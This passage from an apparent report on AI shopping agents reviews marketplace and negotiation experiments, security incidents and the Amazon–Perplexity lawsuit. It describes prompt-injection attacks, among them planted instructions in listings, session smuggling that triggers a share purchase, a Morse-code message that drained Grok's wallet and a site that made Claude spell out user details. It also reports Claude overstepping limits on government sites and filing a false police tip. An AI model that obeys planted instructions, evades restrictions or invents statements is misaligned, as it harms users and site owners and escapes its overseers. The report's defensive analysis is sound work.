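Only part of that premium is manipulation. If a product really is a best-seller, its popularity is some evidence of quality, and a sensible buyer might pay extra. Buecheler and colleagues separated the effect of wording from the effect of information by describing the same fact in two ways: nine in ten buyers keep the product, or one in ten returns it. The favourable wording, of a kind advertisers also use on people, produced one of the largest premiums, although it gave the model no extra information.

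Davidson and colleagues distinguish claims that a reader can assess from techniques that bypass assessment, such as false urgency. They admit that the boundary is unclear, and they think agent advertising differs from human advertising only in degree. A seller can test a thousand slogans overnight on a copy of a customer's agent, whereas the customer would notice if he tested them all on her.

Existing rules do not cover this kind of steering well. Davidson and colleagues surveyed 15 platforms and found that all of them require sellers to tell the truth about their own products, but none protects the agent reading the listing. The honesty rules don't cover the blizyester case because the disclaimer is true and visible, and the lies are on other websites. Davidson and colleagues propose that platforms ban content engineered to steer or hijack an agent.

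The word "steer", taken literally, would cover every best-seller badge, since sellers write those to influence choices too. A narrower rule could ban instructions addressed to an agent and false pages planted to support a listing, but allow true claims, even flattering ones. A platform that bans false product claims can already remove Selection Whisper without a new rule. Davidson and colleagues think that checking every listing for hidden effects on agents would cost too much, and suggest spot checks. A spot check of a stock claim can be as simple as trying to order the cheaper pair.

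## Experiments: agents that bargain and trade with other agents

Unlike a product listing, which is the same for every reader, a seller's agent can ask a shopper's agent about the shopper's budget and adjust its next message based on the reply. One conversation can include an offer of £112, a warning that the price goes up tonight and an instruction disguised as a delivery form, but the shopper normally sees only the result.

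Some of these messages would be acceptable in bargaining between people. A seller may ask about a buyer's budget, and an agent that answers truthfully may cost its principal money even though nobody has lied to it. Experiments need to separate deception, in which the counterparty lies or plants instructions, from poor judgement, in which the agent makes a bad deal without being deceived, because a filter for planted instructions does not improve an agent's bargaining.

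### A simulated market with 300 businesses

In the larger version of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, the agents of 100 customers dealt with the agents of 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in some runs and contractors in others. Each restaurant customer wanted particular dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking or live music. The researchers scored a purchase as

U = V × F − P,

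where P is the price, V is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the order meets all her requirements and 0 if it doesn't. They set V at twice the average price of the dishes. If a meal normally costs $10, a suitable one at $9 leaves her $11 better off, but the same meal at a restaurant without the parking she needs leaves her $9 worse off.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models did better than a rule of buying the cheapest matching menu without checking amenities. But longer lists of search results led to worse choices, and going from three results to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses,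 however many were listed. No business was trying to mislead anyone, so the poor choices were due to the agents' own judgement.

The researchers then added dishonest businesses. Some claimed awards they had not won, invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others planted instructions to agents in their descriptions. The strongest version was a fake emergency notice telling agents to avoid competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the emergency notice had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used planted instructions. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at ignoring planted instructions.

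Every model favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted the first proposal in 60 to 100% of cases and the third hardly ever, which the researchers describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. (That range does not fit every case. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.)

Taking the first offer saves time and costs the customer money only if a better offer arrives later. The selection rates do not show how often that happens. But if most customers use agents with this habit, a business gains more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. Fraudsters can answer faster because they have no stock to check. The marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by collecting proposals for a minute and delivering them together in random order.

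### What a weaker agent costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* measures the financial cost of unequal bargaining. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller of electronics, vehicles and homes, with up to 30 rounds for each deal. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

When DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, the average payment was $1,423,090. With the much weaker GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average rose to $1,452,699, so the buyer overpaid by about $29,600, or 2.1%. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average fell to $1,221,980, so the seller lost about $201,000, or 14.1%. Homes dominate these averages, so the percentages may not hold for cheaper products such as headphones.

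The 14.1% loss is a share of the price, so the seller loses a larger share of the profit. If a dealer pays $16,000 for a car that would normally sell for $20,000, a price 14% lower cuts the profit by 70%, from $4,000 to $1,200.

Some agents broke explicit limits. Buyers running the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their budgets in 11.8% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost 7.9% of the time. A spending cap in the buyer's wallet would stop the overspending, even if the agent had agreed to a price above its budget.

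A spending cap does not stop an agent from overpaying within its budget. Some agents told the seller their budget, despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and then accepted a price above the listed one. Agents with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, with a difference of nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Part of this difference may arise because a buyer with $90 to spend on a $100 item needs a discount of at least 10% to complete a deal. Even so, the budget that spares a shopper confirmation prompts under A-VIP could also raise the price she pays. She might do better to give her agent a limit below her real one and have it check with her if it finds nothing.

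Stronger models capture more of a deal's potential value. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, flagship models fell 1.11 percentage points short of full efficiency and had no failed deals. The weakest group of models fell 8.98 points short, mostly because of failed deals and irrational decisions. But flagship buyers were also better at exploiting a seller in a hurry, so a better model on one side can leave the other side worse off.

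### Trading real goods

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had versions of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The customers were human employees, many of whom tried to trick the agent, nicknamed Claudius. The trial is therefore better evidence of how an agent copes with determined counterparties than of how two agents bargain. Claudius also made many mistakes without being deceived, as these examples from both phases show. The last column gives checks that might have helped.

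| What Claudius did | Did anyone mislead it? | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes for less than it had paid | No | A price floor at cost |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had invented | No | Software that fills in the account details |
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online | No | None that a payment system could apply |
| Gave discounts to customers who pressed for them | Not necessarily, as persuasion was enough | A limit on discounts |
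| Prepared to fix a price for onions in January, which a 1958 US law forbids | No | Legal review |
| Declared an employee the shop's chief executive | Yes, a colleague claimed many votes without evidence | Counting the votes |

The first phase, which Anthropic ran with Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. For the second, the company used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But deception remained a problem, and reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* still found ways to get things for free. Anthropic had not added new defences against manipulation, so the trial doesn't show whether such defences would have worked.

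Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent running on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic found that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Shared blind spots make one agent less useful as a check on another. If an agent accepts one bad request in ten, and a reviewer with independent errors also misses one in ten, one bad request in 100 gets past both. If both make the same errors, one in ten still gets through.

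In a later trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acted for both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave each of them $100. The employees' agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. In the version that was honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

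Anthropic ran three other versions in parallel for comparison. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, each roughly an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices after Anthropic controlled for sellers' asking prices.

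The participants did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Counting how often customers reject their agents' purchases would understate the harm, because a customer who doesn't know that she overpaid has no reason to complain. Shops and banks would also need to compare the prices that different customers' agents pay for the same goods.

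One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His interview had lasted less than ten minutes, and he could not correct the agent afterwards. Nobody had misled the agent, and the purchase would have passed every check in a payment system.

### Ten shares that nobody ordered

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that it calls agent session smuggling. It used a financial assistant that could look up a user's portfolio and buy shares for her. For market news, the assistant consulted a research agent on another system over A2A, which lets agents exchange several messages and remember earlier ones before they finish a task. The attack went like this:

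1. The user asks for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passes the request to the research agent.
2. Before answering, the research agent sends further messages, which it presents as requirements for processing the request.
3. These messages lead the financial assistant to use its share-buying tool, and it buys ten shares.
4. The research agent returns the news summary. In an ordinary chat window, this is all the user would see.

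The financial assistant had become a confused deputy. After it decided to buy and before it made the purchase, software outside the model should have asked the user to confirm the trade, but none did. Verifying the research agent's identity would not have helped, because the assistant had meant to consult that agent. Unit 42 also says the attack does not depend on a flaw in A2A.

Unit 42 mainly recommends pausing before any sensitive action and asking the user through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a push notification. It also suggests comparing each incoming message with the original request and ending the session if they diverge. This should catch a share purchase in the middle of a request for news, but it would be less reliable when a shoe seller's agent asks the buyer's agent to add a £9 waterproofing spray.

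A developer could also have the assistant handle news requests in a session without access to the buying tool. The research agent could still send misleading news, but it could no longer trigger a trade directly.

Unit 42 gave two demonstrations but reported no success rate. In one of them, the research agent used harmless-looking questions to extract the assistant's instructions, its list of tools and the user's chat history. Unit 42 had not seen criminals use the technique, and its parent company sells products for protecting agents. Still, the demonstrations show that a counterparty can spread an attack over a conversation and adapt it to each reply, which text on a web page cannot do.

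### Agreements that software can enforce

Asking the user to confirm an agent's actions protects her from ones she did not want, but it does not make the other side keep its promises. Many researchers therefore want agents to make their commitments in a form that software can check or enforce, even if the agents negotiate in ordinary language.

*Magentic Marketplace* separates conversation from offers. Agents chat freely, but every payment must refer to a structured proposal that lists items and prices. The proposal establishes what the parties agreed to, but it does not ensure that a restaurant delivers the food or that the price was sensible.

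More than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, but it does not address whether agents bargain well, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which examines adding a layer that verifies negotiations. Such a layer could check, for example, for individual rationality, which means that neither side accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. For a seller, this can be as simple as refusing any price below cost. Each side could run the check privately, so that the seller's cost and the buyer's limit stay secret.

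Binding contracts go further because they change agents' incentives. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proved that if agents can see everything relevant and can agree on sufficiently detailed transfers of reward, they do what is best for the group as a whole in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent would gain, at any stage, by changing its own.

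A deposit shows how a contract can work, and why it matters what the contract can observe. Let g be a seller's gain from cheating, t the deposit it forfeits if caught, and q the probability that the contract detects the cheating. Cheating does not pay if

q × t > g.

If a seller saves £70 by not sending the shoes and has deposited £100, the contract must detect more than 70% of missing deliveries. The theorem assumes that everything is observed, so q, the share detected, is 1. In practice, a program can check whether money has moved, but it needs a courier's record or some other outside source to check whether the shoes arrived.

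Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested contracts that agents negotiated for themselves. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, and moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. One agent has red chips and the other blue, so on some boards neither can finish without help. An agent can promise to supply the chip for its partner's later move and then fail to, either by choice or because it has run out of chips. Without contracts, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

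In one version, a language model turned the agents' agreement into a short structured record. Both agents had to approve the record, and software then made the payments automatically. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a language model reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covered the move. On boards where each agent needed the other, both finished in these shares of games:

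| Type of agreement | Both agents finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract in code | 79% |

The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as those in code, so their terms do not explain the difference. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades, and they nearly always cited the contract as the reason when they refused a trade. They seem to have relied too much on the contract, which alone seldom covered everything they needed.

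Software enforces an unfair contract as reliably as a fair one. On boards where only one agent needed help, coded contracts that committed the agents to helping each other move raised the weaker agent's reward by 68% without significantly changing the stronger agent's. But when agents negotiated over final points instead, 39% of the contracts on such boards gave points to only one side.

The experiment tested six models, none of them current. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and all but one played each board once per contract type. A language model wrote the structured record, so a translation mistake could end up in the code unless the agents noticed it before approving.

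ARIA funded a project on the same idea from December 2025 to February 2026. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, project leader Samuele Marro reports that agents can devise useful contracts and enforce them by deploying them as programs on a blockchain. He gives no success rates. Either party could still give the program false information about a delivery, and the program may contain a mistake, so his claim that this enforcement is impossible to undermine is too strong.

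Agents could also show each other how they will behave. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each agent submits a program that plays on its behalf, and the opponent's program can read the code. This lets agents check a promise before relying on it. A shopping agent could hardly publish its whole strategy, though, because the seller would learn the most the agent would pay.

### Repeat customers and real incentives

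A shop that cheats a customer risks losing her future orders, and those of anyone she tells. If that business is worth F to the seller, cheating does not pay when

q × (t + F) > g.

If F is £50 and buyers always notice a missing delivery, the seller who would save £70 by not delivering needs a deposit of only £20. Most of these experiments leave F out. The Microsoft researchers describe their market as static because agents do not learn from earlier purchases, and Wyse and colleagues used one-off games. Such tests may exaggerate how often an established seller's agent would cheat, but they are realistic for a seller who can disappear and return under a new name.

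Repetition has this effect only if it is open-ended. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation between agents, stresses that the players must not know when their dealings will end. If both know that the tenth order is the last, the seller has nothing to lose by cheating on it. The buyer therefore expects to be cheated on the tenth order whatever happens on the ninth, so the seller gains nothing by being honest on the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier order. A shop and its regular customers seldom know which order will be their last, but an agent set up for a single purchase knows there will be no second order.

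The simulations also involve no real money. The agents try to maximise profit because they are prompted to, and nobody loses income if they fail. A real company could adjust its sales agent every night using the previous day's results, and a fraudster would keep whatever wording worked best. In Project Deal the goods were real, but the traders were colleagues who had to meet in person to exchange them. Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial.

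ARIA's Arena is meant to supply some of this pressure. According to ARIA, it will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. Andon Labs is building it with two other companies, BT6 and Amodo Design. ARIA has released an initial specification.

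ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), issued in March, had scheduled the launch for October 2026 rather than early 2027, and set aside about £10 million over three years. It proposed scoring agents separately on how well they complete tasks and follow their security policies. Both scores are necessary because an agent could avoid leaking information by never communicating, but then it couldn't sell anything. The tentative prizes were £250,000 a quarter, shared between the active challenges, and £1 million for each season.

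ARIA also wants to make transcripts and results public, which would let outsiders check whether an agent lost money through deception or its own bad judgement. However, prizes do not fully reproduce a criminal's incentives. A red team that gets caught can try again, but a fraudster may lose an account or go to prison. Anyone who finds a flaw worth more than the prize also has a reason to keep quiet until real shops are using the same software.

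## Deployed systems: measurements and incidents

Test shops and simulated markets show how an agent can fail, while records from deployed systems show how many people let agents buy for them and what has gone wrong. The records for 2026 are limited, and measures of agent commerce differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on what each company counts.

### How much agents buy

AI agents placed about one order in 6,150 (0.016%) on Black Friday 2026, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). More than half of shoppers used AI to choose products, so nearly all of them evidently paid for their purchases themselves. Meta's personal agent, Muse, placed 53% of the agent orders counted by Forter, a fraud-prevention company, according to *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026). When one product accounts for most of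 the orders, the total can change quickly. Such counts miss agents that log in with their users' passwords.

The British retailer John Lewis reported a rise in AI use in shopping from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, but news reports differ on what the percentages measure. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) describes them as the share of searches that originate from AI agents. The News International's *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (2026) describes them as the share of customers who use AI tools such as ChatGPT to search for products. The second description would include a customer who asks ChatGPT about kettles and then buys one herself, and the first might too. The figure comes from one retailer's own data and does not show how many purchases agents made.

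Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites was 91% higher on Cyber Monday than a year before. This figure measures visits and is based on data from Adobe's analytics software. It is hard to interpret without a starting level, because if total visits stayed the same, AI's share could have gone from 1% to about 2% or from 10% to 19%.

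The broadest measure comes from Salesforce, which sells software to retailers. It forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in Cyber Week, 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). This apparently includes purchases that shoppers made themselves after an AI recommended the product. The 21% is about 1,300 times the share of orders that agents placed on Black Friday. The comparison is rough because it sets a forecast of a week's sales against a share of one day's orders, but most of the gap must come from the difference between influencing a purchase and making it.

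Salesforce also reports that sales grew seven times as fast at brands with shopping agents as at brands without them. Salesforce sells such agents, and brands that are already growing can more easily afford them.

China may be well ahead in agent-initiated transactions. Mills reports that Alipay processed 120 million of them in one week of February, or about 17 million a day. However, that figure may well include purchases in which a customer asks an assistant for a coffee and then confirms the payment. Stablecoin payments through x402 are also unclear evidence of agent use, since many of the payers may be ordinary programs.

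Some banks also announced individual agent payments. On 2 March 2026, Santander and Mastercard (2026) announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The agent bought a T-shirt in Spain, according to *Santander and Mastercard Pilot Agentic Commerce* (Grant, 2026). Santander processed the payment through its live systems but in a controlled environment, not as a commercial launch. Australia's first payments with the same Mastercard service had taken place in January and New Zealand's in February, according to Electronic Payments International. In June, Mastercard (2026) announced Ukraine's first. These payments show that a card network can carry an agent's purchase from start to finish, but a single purchase is not enough to measure how often an agent would buy the wrong item.

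### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn visitors' questions into sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including their Salesforce customer databases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes most of the attack, and a law firm's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, describes its first step.

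1. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.
2. From 8 August until at least 18 August, an attacker used them to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys.
3. On 9 August, an attacker also used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift.
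4. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store.
5. On 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The stolen tokens also covered hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. They lost data and credentials, but Larsen and colleagues do not estimate the financial cost of either loss.

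The failure was in the access tokens. Salesforce's own software had no flaw, and it accepted the stolen tokens because they were bearer credentials. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, explains that such attacks often go undetected because the attacker stays within the access a user already has. Revoking the tokens cut off the intruders' access to Salesforce data, but this happened 12 days after the first known misuse. Tokens tied to a separate key would have been harder to use, unless the intruders had taken the key too.

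The Drift incident is good evidence that authority passes to services that nobody has checked. Hundreds of companies had given one supplier standing access to their records, and AI products give companies more reasons to do that. The incident is no evidence that text from strangers corrupts agents' decisions, because nobody had to trick the chatbot, and a newsletter tool with the same tokens would have exposed the same data.

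### A wallet emptied through Morse code

Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, answers people's posts on the social network X. A cryptocurrency service called Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. In May 2026 an attacker emptied it of 3 billion DRB tokens, a minor cryptocurrency. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reconstruct the theft:

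1. The attacker gave the wallet an NFT, a one-off digital token, which reportedly unlocked Bankr's transfer functions for it.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X.
3. Grok translated the message into plain English in a public reply, which also tagged Bankr's bot.
4. The bot, which watched for commands in public posts, treated Grok's reply as an order and sent the tokens to the attacker.

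CryptoSlate could not review the original message, which had disappeared from X, and considers the NFT only part of the explanation. The transfer is certain because it is recorded on the blockchain. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* values it at about $174,000 at the time. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr reported that about 80% of the money had been returned and the rest was in dispute. At the $174,000 valuation, the unreturned portion is about $35,000.

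Authentication worked, since the reply came from Grok's account and nobody stole a private key. Authorization failed because Bankr's bot accepted a public post as the wallet owner's consent, although a stranger had supplied the words. Grok was a confused deputy, and according to Bankr's founder, there was no administrator at xAI who could have been asked to confirm.

Most of the money was returned, but that did not fix the fault. Bankr could prevent a repeat by asking for confirmation through a separate channel, or limit the damage with a daily cap.

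The theft depended only partly on an AI agent. A simple program that translated Morse code and posted the result from an account with a wallet would have been just as useful to the attacker. But no sensible person would connect a wallet to such a program, while people do give wallets to chatbots because they expect them to use money intelligently. A chatbot also accepts so many kinds of input that its developer cannot easily list the dangerous ones.

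Live Bitcoin News reports that an earlier chatbot with a wallet, built by an OpenAI developer, sent away its entire $250,000 holding in a meme coin.

### A personal assistant that gave away its user's details

A web address can carry information out of a conversation, because whoever runs a site can see which pages a visitor requests. Developers therefore restrict the addresses an assistant may open. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described in July how a researcher named Ayush had bypassed such a restriction in Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

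Claude's web tool could follow links on any page it had already opened. Ayush built a test site that falsely told AI assistants they had to identify their user to enter, and offered links for each letter. Willison reports that Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following these links. The site showed the misleading text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing wrong.

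This was a demonstration, and nobody lost money. A real fraudster could use the details to help impersonate the victim's bank over the phone. The attack exploited a gap in a conventional rule about permitted addresses. Forbidding the tool to follow links would close the gap, but a shopping assistant could then no longer open the page for a pair of running shoes from a shop's list. Keeping personal details out of any session that opens unfamiliar sites would restrict the assistant less, at least until checkout, when it needs those details.

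Of these incidents, this one depended most clearly on an agent, because an ordinary browser does not follow instructions in a page's text. A fake login page can ask a person for the same details, but she has to type them in herself and may wonder why. The case also shows a drawback of having agents identify themselves honestly, as Web Bot Auth encourages. Identification helps honest shops recognise an assistant, but it also lets a dishonest shop show the assistant a different page.

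### Agents that overstep with no attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude overstepped during tests and the company's internal work. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

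IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. The White House, in a statement quoted by IANS, referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions can be right, because Anthropic was describing the damage and the White House the lack of permission. For example, a police department may spend only a few minutes on a false witness statement but would still object to receiving it.

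According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic notified the agencies and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects websites from Anthropic's tests but not from customers' agents, which need the live web to shop.

Ordinary software could have caused some of these incidents. A test script pointed at a live site by mistake, for example, also submits real forms. But the script submits only what its developer wrote, so it would not compose a witness statement. When a site rejects a request, the script stops or retries the same request instead of looking for another way in.

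That difference matters for payments, although purchases are not among the four categories of behaviour in Anthropic's report. A declined card, a spending limit or a request for confirmation can stop an agent from finishing a task. An agent that treats these as problems to get around might try a second card or split an order in two. Limits that the agent cannot alter still work, but fraud scores are a poor defence because they are designed to detect thieves, and this agent belongs to the customer.

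In *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*, Furze describes similar behaviour from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Furze gave the agent a task that seemed simple, but it went to extreme lengths to finish it, took advantage of Furze's own security lapses and overstepped clear boundaries. Furze accepts most of the blame and expects such accidents to become more common.

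Neither account gives a failure rate, which would require knowing how many tasks Claude completed without incident. OpenAI's tests with ambiguous instructions measured how often agents made unauthorised transactions, but OpenAI deliberately chose tasks in which such transactions were hard to avoid.

### The missing loss figures

These counts and incidents do not give a reliable figure for fraud losses through shopping agents. NatWest, Bank of America and other banks warned of such fraud in September, but Reuters' report on the risks gave no total. The sceptics' calculation of expected loss therefore still uses an invented 1% chance of an unwanted purchase.

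Low volume is part of the reason. At the Black Friday rate, a shop with a million orders would have about 163 from agents. Suppose one human order in 1,000 is fraudulent and agents' orders are five times as likely to be. The shop would expect 0.8 fraudulent orders from agents and have a 44% chance of seeing none. A shop that saw none could not tell whether agents' orders were safer than people's or several times riskier. A card network could pool the records of thousands of shops if it knew which orders came from agents.

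It often won't know. Losses that involve agents end up in different records, few of which have a place for the agent:

| What happened | Where the loss would appear | Why the agent may be missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses an agent to spend on a stolen card | Card fraud | The thief has no reason to disclose it |
| A seller deceives an honest agent | A dispute, if the customer notices | The order passed every check |
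| An agent buys the wrong thing by itself | Returns and refunds | The shop sees a customer who changed her mind |
| Someone steals an agent's access token | A data breach | Any fraud may come months later, at another company |

Better labelling would help with the first three. Mastercard says its service makes agents visible participants in the payment flow, and the banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. Agents that use their owners' passwords would still go unlabelled.

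### Who publishes incidents, and why

Many accounts of attacks on agents come from security companies, which tend to write about problems their products address. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, a post for the testing company Giskard, recounts the Morse code theft and then explains how readers can test their own agents. The account may be accurate, but a testing company has little reason to write about a wallet that worked properly or a theft that testing would not have prevented.

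Counting articles can overstate the number of incidents. BeInCrypto, CryptoSlate, Live Bitcoin News, Giskard and the OECD's monitor all describe the same token theft. Cryptocurrency losses are also easier to find than others because the transfers are public, while a bank can refund a customer without anyone else hearing about it.

Victims have reasons to keep quiet. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's report asked not to be named, so Anthropic gave less detail about each case. Other victims, such as the Project Deal participants whose weaker agents got them worse prices, don't know they have lost anything. Early reports can also be too reassuring. On 26 August 2025, Larsen and colleagues passed on Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but withdrew that advice two days later.

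People who want to report a problem may have trouble finding the right procedure. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that AI vulnerabilities often fit badly into existing disclosure procedures, and describes the evidence on prompt injection and the misuse of agents as uneven. An ordinary software flaw usually affects particular versions and goes away with a patch, but a prompt injection may work three times in ten and stop working after an update. This makes it hard to confirm that the vulnerability exists, and even harder to establish that it has been fixed.

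Vendors probably exaggerate the danger because it is in their interest, while victims who stay silent hide some of it. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so we cannot assume they cancel out.

Small, supervised deployments also bias the measurements, because they attract few criminals. A bank that watches an agent buy one T-shirt will catch most mistakes, and no fraudster will have prepared for that purchase. Even on the open web, a seller can expect agents to place only about one order in 6,150, so a false stock claim planted for agents to read would influence few purchases. If agents placed one order in ten, the same claim could influence 615 times as many purchases at no extra cost to the seller.

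## Court rulings, bank decisions and consumer surveys

Courts and banks have had to decide what agents may do, and who pays for the agents' mistakes, without reliable loss figures. A ruling shows how the law treats one set of facts, and a bank's policy shows what risks the bank will accept, but neither measures how often agents go wrong.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

The most important ruling so far concerns Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whose optional Assistant can shop inside a customer's logged-in Amazon account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to make the Assistant send a label that would let Amazon recognise and block it.

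In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop. Amazon complained that Comet evaded identification and did not let shoppers add a product to an upcoming delivery. It also complained that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

Amazon sued four days later. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf. In its complaint, Amazon called this trespass by "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon asked for damages and a court order. Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to the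 trade publication Payments Dive.

Both companies had money at stake. PPC Land points out that Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing a feature that buys from other companies' websites. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wanted to promote these tools and "bombard" users with advertising. Sponsored results have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the right product. Perplexity wanted its customers to be able to use the largest online shop without having to agree terms with Amazon. Amazon's security complaints may still be true, but these commercial interests are a reason to want evidence for them.

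Amazon publicly compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison makes a good case for having agents identify themselves, but it is less convincing as an argument for letting Amazon refuse them, because Comet's users already have Amazon accounts and could place the same orders themselves.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found it a close question but concluded that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold before its start date of 17 March, according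 to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The user accesses Amazon, not Perplexity

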